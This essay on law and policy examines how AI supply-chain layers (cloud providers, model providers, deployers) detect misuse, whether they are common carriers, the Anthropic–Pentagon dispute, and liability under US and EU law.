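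Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless, and they want everyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They object to relying on the model's own judgement, which still allows many checks by the company that runs the model.

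### Misuse spread across many deployers

Both arguments are weakest when no single deployer can see the misuse. Suppose a fraudster wants 10,000 phishing emails and opens accounts with 50 writing apps that all use the same model. Each app receives 200 requests for polite messages about an unpaid invoice, which is normal for a small business. The model provider receives all 10,000 requests, which may all mention the same invented company and web address.

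In this case the model provider has the necessary information that the deployers lack. Phone companies similarly spot robocalls by comparing calls to many customers. The provider can recognise these emails as phishing by looking at them as a group, although Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the model can't recognise any one of them. This is a reason to distinguish what a model can detect from what its provider can detect.

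The provider can do this only if it keeps the requests and compares them across customers. Anthropic prohibits coordinating malicious activity across several accounts, and no individual deployer could enforce that rule. Deployers could help by attaching a coded identifier to each user's requests, so that the provider could ask them to suspend one user instead of cutting off the whole app. An honest chain of shops might send the same offer through several apps, so a person should review any match before anyone loses an account.

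A fraudster who uses models from three different providers could go undetected by all of them. The providers would then have to share information to see the whole pattern. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers join platforms for sharing threat intelligence, mainly to learn about new techniques. Using such a platform to compare individual customers would need much stronger privacy protection.

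### What each layer can conclude about the firm and the criminal

Suppose again that the coding assistant runs on Claude, and that the security firm has Red Team Access and permission to work for clients. Anthropic's programme extends to outside platforms that support it, so the firm should be able to link its approval to the assistant. The criminal, who has no approval, sends the same request for attack code.

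| Layer | The security firm | The criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker and cloud provider | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Model provider without vetting | Possibly misuse | Possibly misuse |
| Model provider with vetting | A genuine testing firm, which probably has permission | An unverified user, who may be honest |
| Deployer that asks only for an email address | Possibly misuse | Possibly misuse |
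| Deployer that checks its customers | A testing firm with a plausible contract for this server | Someone with no contract, or perhaps a forged one |

Vetting makes the biggest difference. It lets the model provider learn directly from the firm what only the deployer would otherwise know, so the provider can answer the firm's request and block the criminal's, even though the two are worded almost identically. Without vetting, the provider must treat both requests alike, and either helps the criminal or obstructs the firm.

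The provider still doesn't know whether the second user is a criminal. The same unverified request could come from a student testing a home server or a small firm waiting for approval. Anthropic recognises this in its policy, which states that a block doesn't in itself indicate a violation.

The provider also hasn't checked this particular job. The credentials Anthropic accepts from an established testing firm don't include the contract for each test, so a dishonest employee could use the firm's access to attack someone who never agreed to be tested. The deployer is better placed to notice this because it can ask for the contract and may see from the uploaded files that the employee has started working on a server the contract doesn't mention.

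Only the server's owner knows for certain whether a test is authorized, and the owner is outside the AI supply chain. A careful deployer could ask the owner to place a short code on the server before the assistant writes an attack, as companies already do to prove they control a website. A forged contract wouldn't pass this check. But attack code for common web-server software usually works on every server with the same flaw, so someone who gets it with one owner's permission can still use it against another owner's server.

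## Are cloud companies and model providers common carriers?

No federal statute makes cloud companies or model providers common carriers. A court would therefore apply the two-part test from the *NARUC* cases to each service separately, asking whether the company serves everyone without discriminating among customers and whether customers send messages of their own design.

Cloud companies come closest to being common carriers when they rent out chips. Almost anyone with a payment card can rent a standard machine at a posted price and run their own software on it. Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) add in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* that computing power is easy to meter and that the cloud doesn't adapt to each user. Several states' attempts to classify social media sites and Google's search engine as common carriers have met legal challenges because those services adapt to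 each user.

Cloud companies give some customers, including the biggest, special terms. They give credits to startups and discounts to customers who commit to spending large sums, and they make partnership deals with AI developers on largely secret terms. A company that sets its terms one customer at a time isn't acting as a common carrier in those dealings. A court could treat rentals at posted prices as common carriage and the partnerships as private contracts, but the duty to serve would then not cover the customers who train the most advanced models.

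A cloud company that hosts ready-made models has two groups of customers. Businesses that want to use a model can usually sign up at a posted price. Developers that want to offer their model there need an agreement with the cloud company, which chooses which models to list.

A model provider is only partly open to the public. A startup can create an account and pay by the token, but the provider vets customers for some security and biology work and may drop a customer for commercial reasons.

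| Question | Cloud renting chips | Cloud hosting models | Model API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it serve all comers? | Largely, for standard machines | Largely, for users of models; not for developers | For ordinary access, with exceptions |
| Does it negotiate terms singly? | With its largest customers | With developers and large users | With large businesses |
| Do customers have alternatives? | A few large clouds and some smaller ones | Other clouds, or the developer's own API | Other closed models, or open-weight ones |
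| Whose content is it? | The customer's | The model's, in response to the customer | The model's, in response to the customer |

The availability of other providers matters to whether lawmakers should impose a duty to serve, but it doesn't determine whether a company is a common carrier. Imposing that duty would almost certainly require a new statute, because storing and processing data fits the category of "information services" even more clearly than broadband does.

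### Carrying a message and writing one

The most fundamental difference between a model provider and a telephone company, shown in the last row of the table, is that the provider's model writes the content it sends to the user. US telecommunications law defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content. A telephone company does this when a criminal reads attack code to a friend over the phone, whereas a model provider receives a one-line request and its model writes the code.

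A telephone company treats two callers equally by connecting both calls, but a model has no comparable neutral output, because its developer's training choices affect how it answers everybody. If a duty to serve covered a model's answers as well as access to it, the provider would have to supply anything lawful that a customer requested. Telegraph companies had to send their customers' messages, but nobody expected them to write any. A duty to accept customers is therefore much easier to defend than a duty to fulfil every request.

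Some uses of a model fall in between, such as correcting the spelling in a customer's letter, where the model adds little of its own. A cloud company that rents chips to someone running an open-weight model chooses neither the model nor the requests, so it is much closer to a carrier.

### Editorial discretion after *Moody v. NetChoice*

Companies that make choices about content may also have a constitutional defence against carriage duties. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large social media companies could remove, rank or label users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws might cover. But the majority said that a company engages in protected expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed under its own content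 rules.

The majority did not extend this to everything a platform does. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, the majority suggested that Facebook's direct messages might differ from its News Feed, because delivering messages involves less editorial choice. Direct messaging is also the service most like a telephone call.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote the majority needed, questioned whether the First Amendment protects content moderation when AI decides what to remove. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes her example of people who decide to remove posts promoting a political candidate and create an algorithm to find them. She wrote that the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about owners who tell an AI tool to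 remove "hateful" content and leave it to determine what is hateful. The Nation (2024) quotes her asking whether a human being has then made an expressive choice.

Her examples suggest that the answer depends on the safeguard. A developer that decides its model must never help build a bomb, and trains it to refuse, resembles the people in the first example, while one that leaves the model to judge what is harmful is closer to the second. *Moody* also concerned the selection of other people's posts, whereas a model produces new sentences. This difference may strengthen a developer's claim, because its product creates the content, or weaken it, because nobody at the company chose the words.

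Barthold argues in *AI + 1A* (2026) that *Moody* protects developers' choices about training data, guardrails and the aims they train a model to follow. He adds that Americans have a separate right to receive ideas from any source. Anthropic's supporters made a similar argument about Claude's safeguards in their *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the Pentagon dispute described below.

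Courts have not settled the matter. In 2025 a federal judge hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The judge did let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case settled without a definitive answer, as Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*

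Even if courts accept Barthold's view, it is a stronger objection to some carrier duties than to others. A law that made a developer supply answers it had trained its model to refuse would interfere with its choices about content, while requiring the same price and speed for two similar customers would mostly leave those choices alone.

### Windsurf and the neutrality proposals

The main proposal for AI models, *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), concerns access, price and quality of service. The report, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, uses Windsurf as its main example. Windsurf is a coding assistant that used a version of Anthropic's Claude by default. By April 2025 it had annualized revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. Less than a month after press reports of a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to some Claude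 models within five days.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritizing capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic's own Claude Code also competed with Windsurf. Some frustrated users left Windsurf. OpenAI never completed its purchase of the company, which ended up with a different owner. In January 2026, Anthropic reportedly restricted the AI developer xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, another company's coding tool.

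Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, object to model providers using control of the model against customers who compete with them, though not to providers building their own applications. They compare such discrimination to the way internet providers blocked competing voice and video services, and they want the kind of nondiscrimination duty that lawmakers once placed on railways and telephone companies.

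The Vanderbilt report's sample statute takes its central rule from the Communications Act. A model provider could not unreasonably discriminate among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions, though it could charge more for faster service. It also could not favour its own affiliates when computing power is scarce, charge customers for switching to another model, or use confidential information from an app to compete with that app. It would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

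The draft sets no minimum company size, so it would cover a small startup as well as OpenAI. Its definition of a "foundation model" includes any AI component that uses statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which describes an ordinary spam filter. Congress would need to add a size threshold and narrow the definition.

Nie and colleagues propose going further and treating cloud computing as a public utility. State utility commissions would enforce transparent prices, equal treatment and standards that let different companies' services work together. Their precedent is the railways, which gave Standard Oil secret rebates of up to 50% while farmers paid full price. There is some evidence of favouritism in the cloud too. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve an AI developer it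 had partnered with.

Public utilities are usually monopolies, however, and the large cloud companies compete with each other. The proposal is also vague about misuse. Nie and colleagues criticize Amazon for suspending the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Amazon said at the time that Parler couldn't effectively remove posts inciting violence. Nie and colleagues want private companies to make fewer such decisions, but they don't explain what a cloud utility should do about a nudify website.

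Some experts argue that neutrality may be unnecessary because no model provider can mistreat its customers for long before a competitor releases something better. The market has moved quickly, with OpenAI's share of business spending on model access falling from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a succession of short monopolies could be worse for application companies than one long one, because a few months' advantage may decide which products survive. Windsurf's experience supports both sides. It now offers more than 20 models, so it had alternatives, but it lost customers before it could adjust.

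A duty to supply rivals might also backfire. The sample statute applies to models that a company offers to others, so a developer could avoid it by keeping its best model for its own products.

### How neutrality can coexist with misuse controls

A provider worried about a discrimination claim may hesitate to cut off a suspicious customer, which is the safety objection to treating it as a common carrier. In principle the conflict is small, because a rule against discrimination requires equal treatment only for similar customers. A verified security firm and an anonymous account differ enough that a provider could supply attack code to the first and refuse the second. It could also scan everyone's requests for signs of crime, as long as it didn't use what it learned to copy a customer's product.

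Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for unlawful activity, AI efforts of adversarial nations, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. The last exception is misworded in their draft. It states that nothing in the statute requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", which, read literally, excuses providers from protecting anyone. Ramzanali and Rajan presumably meant to let providers act against misuse without breaking the neutrality rule.

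Even if the sentence were corrected, a provider allowed to refuse anyone it considers a security risk could describe many of its competitors that way. Coding assistants are especially exposed because they send a lot of code that an attacker could also use. The exception would then leave the rule with little effect. Anthropic gave two explanations for dropping Windsurf, capacity and competition, which shows how hard it can be to establish a company's real reason.

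Another exception lets providers refuse companies that the federal government has listed as national security risks. The government could therefore remove a company's protection just by listing it.

The robocall and net neutrality rules kept their exceptions narrow by barring companies from using them as an excuse to hurt competitors. A similar rule could require a model provider to show evidence of misuse and hold its own products to the same standard. If Anthropic would suspend only the Claude Code subscriber who made a request, it should not close a competing assistant's entire account because one of that assistant's subscribers made the same request.

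Some safety rules would still be hard to judge. Anthropic's cyber programme, for instance, doesn't yet let a company relax the filters for customers who write their own prompts. The maker of an independent coding assistant could complain that this favours Claude Code, whose users can apply to Anthropic directly. Anthropic could answer that it has checked those users itself. Both might be right, and a regulator would have to decide whether a less restrictive check was available.

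### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. This resembled the duty of telegraph companies, as common carriers, to send messages without asking why. But telegraph companies owed that duty to the whole public by law, while the department was a single customer seeking a contract term that no law required Anthropic to accept.

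Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for these agencies already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

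On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the department had many other suppliers, but he threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would effectively have been compulsory carriage, but he chose the designation.

Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

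The courts have reached opposite results on the two designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems. She held that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage and that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. But she accepted that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

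On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law but disagreed with her about the department's motive, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Both free-speech rulings dealt mainly with Anthropic's public advocacy, so they do little to settle whether Claude's safeguards are protected expression.

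The two courts also emphasized different kinds of control. Lin described the military usage policy as purely contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or enforce the policy by technical means. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department couldn't keep using old versions forever. The majority's argument therefore relies on the feature that makes a model provider unlike a common carrier, since a telephone company has no such influence over what its callers say.

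Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law covered deceptive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of its own terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, similarly argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers.

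In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department's position. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but thinks that letting a supplier of critical AI keep control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty. Commanders' need for reliable software is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason for a designation that also restricts what the department's contractors can use. A penalty for refusing such a powerful customer can have much the same effect as a duty to serve.

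On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law.

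## Who is liable when an AI service is misused?

Suppose the criminal uses the coding assistant's attack code to break into a company's server and steal its customer records. The criminal is liable, but may never be identified or may have no money. The victim's lawyers will therefore consider suing the software company that sells the assistant, the model provider and the cloud provider. A telegraph company could usually defend itself against such a claim by arguing that it had only carried a message. No equally settled rule covers AI companies, and their legal risk differs greatly from layer to layer.

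### When should a gatekeeper pay?

Gatekeeper liability makes a company pay for someone else's wrongdoing that it could have stopped by refusing to cooperate. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) named this kind of liability, and *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applied Kraakman's theory to the internet.

Kraakman set four conditions for gatekeeper liability. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter serious misconduct, and the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier, and be able to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the cost to innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper.

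A cloud provider that rents out machines doesn't meet the detection condition for most misuse, because its billing records look the same for honest and criminal customers. It comes closer to meeting the condition with a nudify website, because anyone can see the site's purpose on its home page. But refusing to host the site may not prevent much misuse, since the site can move to another host.

A model provider can read requests and already pays for filters and reviewers, so detecting misuse costs it less. It also has some motive of its own to prevent misuse, because a scandal would damage its reputation. But it cannot reliably stop misuse, since a criminal it refuses can turn to an open-weight model.

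Liability could change the deployer's behaviour more than anyone else's, because the deployer can learn the most about a customer's purpose and often has the least motive to ask. But the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on a company without money. A startup with $10,000 in monthly revenue would go bankrupt whether it owed $500,000 or $5 million, so the larger sum gives it no extra reason to be careful.

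Kraakman also distinguished several jobs a gatekeeper can do. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing, a bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. A cloud provider can be a bouncer, but only a model provider or deployer sees enough to be a chaperone. Zittrain points out that being a chaperone is much more demanding than being a bouncer.

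The least-cost avoider test instead assigns liability to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 companies run web-server software with the same flaw, and each could fix it for $50, or $50,000 in total. The coding assistant has 500 subscribers who ask for attack code, and checking that each has permission would cost the deployer $20, or $10,000 in total. If both measures work equally well, the deployer is the least-cost avoider. If only 100 companies have the flaw, they can fix it for $5,000 in total, so they are the least-cost avoiders. A court that looks only at the one company that sued could easily miss that the result depends on these totals, because that company could have protected itself for $50.

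Even a well-placed gatekeeper may be the wrong company to sue. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to direct penalties deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is very hard to show. Who should be liable may also depend on the type of misuse. Mann's *The promise of Internet intermediary liability* considers counterfeit goods and internet gambling separately, and looks at payment companies and auction sites as well as internet providers.

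### *Cox v. Sony*

American courts have recently made it harder to hold companies liable for their customers' wrongdoing. The most important ruling for internet companies is the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

Cox sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software traced illegal copying to particular internet connections. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years. Cox warned subscribers, suspended those who drew more notices, and considered terminating their service after 13. Cox said this system had ended 98% of the infringement identified. The music companies replied that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

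All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company contributes to a customer's infringement only if it intends people to use its service to infringe, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough.

A copyright owner can prove intent in two ways. The first is to show that the company induced the infringement. In *Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that two file-sharing companies could be liable because they promoted their software as a tool for copying music and films illegally. The second is to show that the company tailored its service to infringement, so that it has no substantial lawful use. In 1984, the court refused to hold Sony liable for selling the Betamax video recorder because people could also use it lawfully, to record a programme and watch it later.

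Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but objected to limiting liability to these two routes. She argued that earlier cases had left room for others, such as aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone commit a wrong. She would have ruled for Cox on the narrower ground that it didn't know which person had broken the law, because a notice identified only a connection, which a whole household or dormitory might share.

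She also thought the majority had made the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 pointless. The act protects internet companies from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Under the new rule, she wrote, a company could safely sell a connection to a customer who said his last provider had dropped him for piracy. Thomas answered that the act only created a defence and had never made anyone liable.

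Scholars have criticised the reasoning more than the outcome. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) argues that the majority misdescribed earlier cases and distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent", but it warns critics not to lose sight of the larger picture. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the ruling will also make it harder to sue AI companies over users' infringement, and that Congress could change the standard if it disagrees.

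*Cox* left vicarious liability, another copyright rule, in place. Under this rule, a company can be liable for an infringement it doesn't know about if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. An appeals court had rejected this claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A model provider that charges by the token earns money from each infringing request and can refuse requests. It could reply that it earns the same from a lawful request of the same length, but its position is weaker than Cox's.

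### *Twitter v. Taamneh*, and why a cloud provider is safer

The U.S. Supreme Court had taken a similar approach to terrorism in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The court held that the companies had not aided and abetted the attack, because they had mostly failed to act and had no legal duty to cut off customers who used their services for illegal purposes.

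The companies' algorithms had also recommended Islamic State videos to some users. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the court did not regard these recommendations as active help because the algorithms sorted all content in the same way. In 2025 the court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. The makers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly shown that the makers knew which dealers were breaking the law.

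These cases apply well to a cloud provider. It rents the same machines to everyone, the machines have many lawful uses, and the provider doesn't know what the criminal asked the AI. In the running example, two other companies also stand between it and the criminal. A cloud provider that only rents out machines would probably have a strong defence even under Sotomayor's approach.

A model provider can make some of the same arguments, since its model also has many lawful uses and training the model to refuse attack code discourages misuse, as Cox's warnings did. But the provider can know much more than Cox did. If its reviewers read a customer's plan to attack a particular hospital and leave the account open, the provider can hardly claim that it knew only of misuse in general. Its help is also more specific than Cox's, because the model writes code for the criminal's particular purpose.

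Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023) notes that the court in *Taamneh* did not rule out liability for a company that provides routine services in an unusual way, or that sells a terrorist group sufficiently "dangerous wares". An AI system that can design a weapon might count as such wares, though the seller would still have to give fairly direct and substantial help to be liable.

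The bigger difference is that all these cases concern liability for somebody else's wrong, whereas a victim can also accuse a model provider of its own wrong, such as carelessly releasing a defective product. The victim then doesn't have to prove that the provider intended to help anyone do harm. A cloud provider that supplies only working machines is much less exposed to that accusation.

### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

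Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from most claims over users' posts, arose from two cases against early online services. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe was not liable for a newsletter on its service because it had no reason to know the newsletter was defamatory. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its message boards. As Zittrain notes, the second court recognised that Prodigy might want to become more passive to avoid liability. Congress passed Section 230 partly so that trying to remove bad material would not increase a company's legal risk.

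The protection covers only information from "another information content provider", which means any person or company responsible even in part for creating it. When a web host stores a customer's page, the customer is the creator. A chatbot's answer is different because the company's own model writes it. Reason reports that former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, says it does not protect the company behind a chatbot. According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, no court has explicitly extended the protection to answers from generative AI.

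AI companies have been cautious about relying on Section 230. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not used this defence against a lawsuit over its chatbots, which he took as a sign that companies doubt it would work. But Lawler (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* that OpenAI did raise it in a suit by the family of Adam Raine. Tran's (2026) claim in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* that nobody has materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text therefore seems too strong.

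Liability may depend on how much the AI contributes. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026) explain in *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* that a platform keeps its protection from liability if its software suggests keywords and the advertiser chooses among them. But if other courts follow a March 2026 ruling against Meta, platforms could lose that protection for advertisements that their own AI tools produce. By the same reasoning, an AI provider is easier to defend if its model corrects the spelling in a fraudster's email than if it writes the whole email.

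### Chatbots as defective products

People suing chatbot companies have mostly argued that the chatbot is a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, and avoided arguments about who published what. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes suits that combine this theory with older ones such as negligence and wrongful death.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her teenage son, who had talked with Character.AI's chatbots for months, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims against the company, its founders and Google continue, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

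Google did not run the app, but Garcia alleged that it had helped develop the underlying technology and had supplied cloud computing. The judge let her argue that Google had made a component of a defective product and knowingly helped distribute it. The ruling is one of the clearest signs that liability can extend to upstream suppliers, but it depended on Google's alleged involvement in the design and knowledge of the danger, which most cloud providers would lack. The case later settled before these allegations were tested.

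In the Raine case, OpenAI responded that the 16-year-old's death resulted from his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It noted that its terms forbid teenagers from using the service without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. Such terms may help a company defend itself against a user who accepted them, but they help much less against a claim by someone the user attacked, who never agreed to them. A company may also struggle to argue that a use was unforeseeable if its own terms prohibit it.

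Suits by people other than the user are closer to the case of the stolen customer records. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow has also disputed the company's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge refused to pause another suit, over a murder-suicide, while a similar one continued in state court. That ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

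OpenAI's argument about knowledge will be hard to assess without the gunman's conversations. If he asked a few ordinary questions about guns, the company's role resembles a library's. If he described his target and date over several weeks, the question is whether a reasonable company would have noticed, given that model providers advertise their ability to notice such things.

States are suing too. Texas accuses OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law by releasing a chatbot that gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. In such a case, a state can focus on what the company told customers about safety and may not need to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death.

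### Proposals in Congress and the states

On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from holding AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". States could still enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. If Congress adopted the recommendation, it would largely settle the question of liability for misuse in developers' favour, but the recommendation itself does not change the law.

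Tran is mainly concerned that nobody has defined where a product's design ends and a user's conduct begins. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a plan for users in crisis. A company without a plan breaks the law whatever its users do, so Tran expects such a rule to survive a legal challenge. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapt the safeguards would be more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for what users did.

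The same problem would arise if a state required model providers to verify customers before supplying attack code. The state would call this a design rule, but a developer fined after a break-in would say it was being held liable for a criminal's act. Tran thinks the uncertainty could push states towards narrow rules. Such rules might be clearer, but they would discourage the continuous monitoring that model providers are best placed to do.

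The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. It would treat a deployer as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about the systems. Hawley's 2023 bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230 did not become law.

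Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so the law does not settle how a court should divide responsibility among the model provider, the deployer and the criminal.

### Conduits, caches and hosts in European law

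European law classifies intermediaries by what they do with other people's information. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 17, 2024, protects three kinds of service. A mere conduit, such as an internet access company, is not liable for what it transmits if it doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the content. A caching service has similar protection for temporary copies that speed up delivery. A host, which stores information for customers, is protected until it learns of something illegal, and must then quickly remove it or block access.

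The Act also forbids EU countries from making these companies monitor everything they carry or store. A company that looks for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith doesn't lose its protection for doing so, which avoids the problem Prodigy faced.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show what a court may order instead. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian music-rights society wanted an internet access company to filter all its customers' traffic for illegal music, indefinitely and at the company's expense. The court refused, partly because the filter would have monitored every customer and might have blocked lawful files. In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), film companies wanted an Austrian access company to block a website that offered pirated films. The court allowed such an order and let the company choose how to comply. But the block had to seriously discourage visits to the site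 without needlessly cutting users off from lawful material, and users had to be able to challenge it in court.

A European court could therefore probably order a host to stop serving a particular nudify website, but not to inspect every customer's machines for others. The Act also requires hosts to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, a limited form of Kraakman's whistleblower role.

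A model API doesn't fit any of the three categories well, because it returns new content written by its own model. If courts decide that it is not an intermediary, the model provider loses the Act's protection from liability for those answers. The provider may also lose the protection from general monitoring duties, so European countries would be freer to make it scan requests than to make a cloud host do so.

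### The AI Act's division of duties

The EU's AI Act assigns safety duties directly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act's three main roles as model providers, system providers and deployers. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority. Under the Act, then, the software company that sells the coding assistant is a system provider, and the security firm that uses it is the deployer.

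| Service or business | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content delivery company | Caching, for temporary copies | No main role |
| Cloud that rents out machines | Usually hosting | No main role |
| Model API | No clear category | Model provider |
| Coding assistant's seller | Hosting for uploaded files, but doubtful for the model's answers | System provider |
| Security firm using the assistant | Customer | Deployer |

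The duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers must give information about their models to companies that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Under a voluntary Code of Practice, they must always consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

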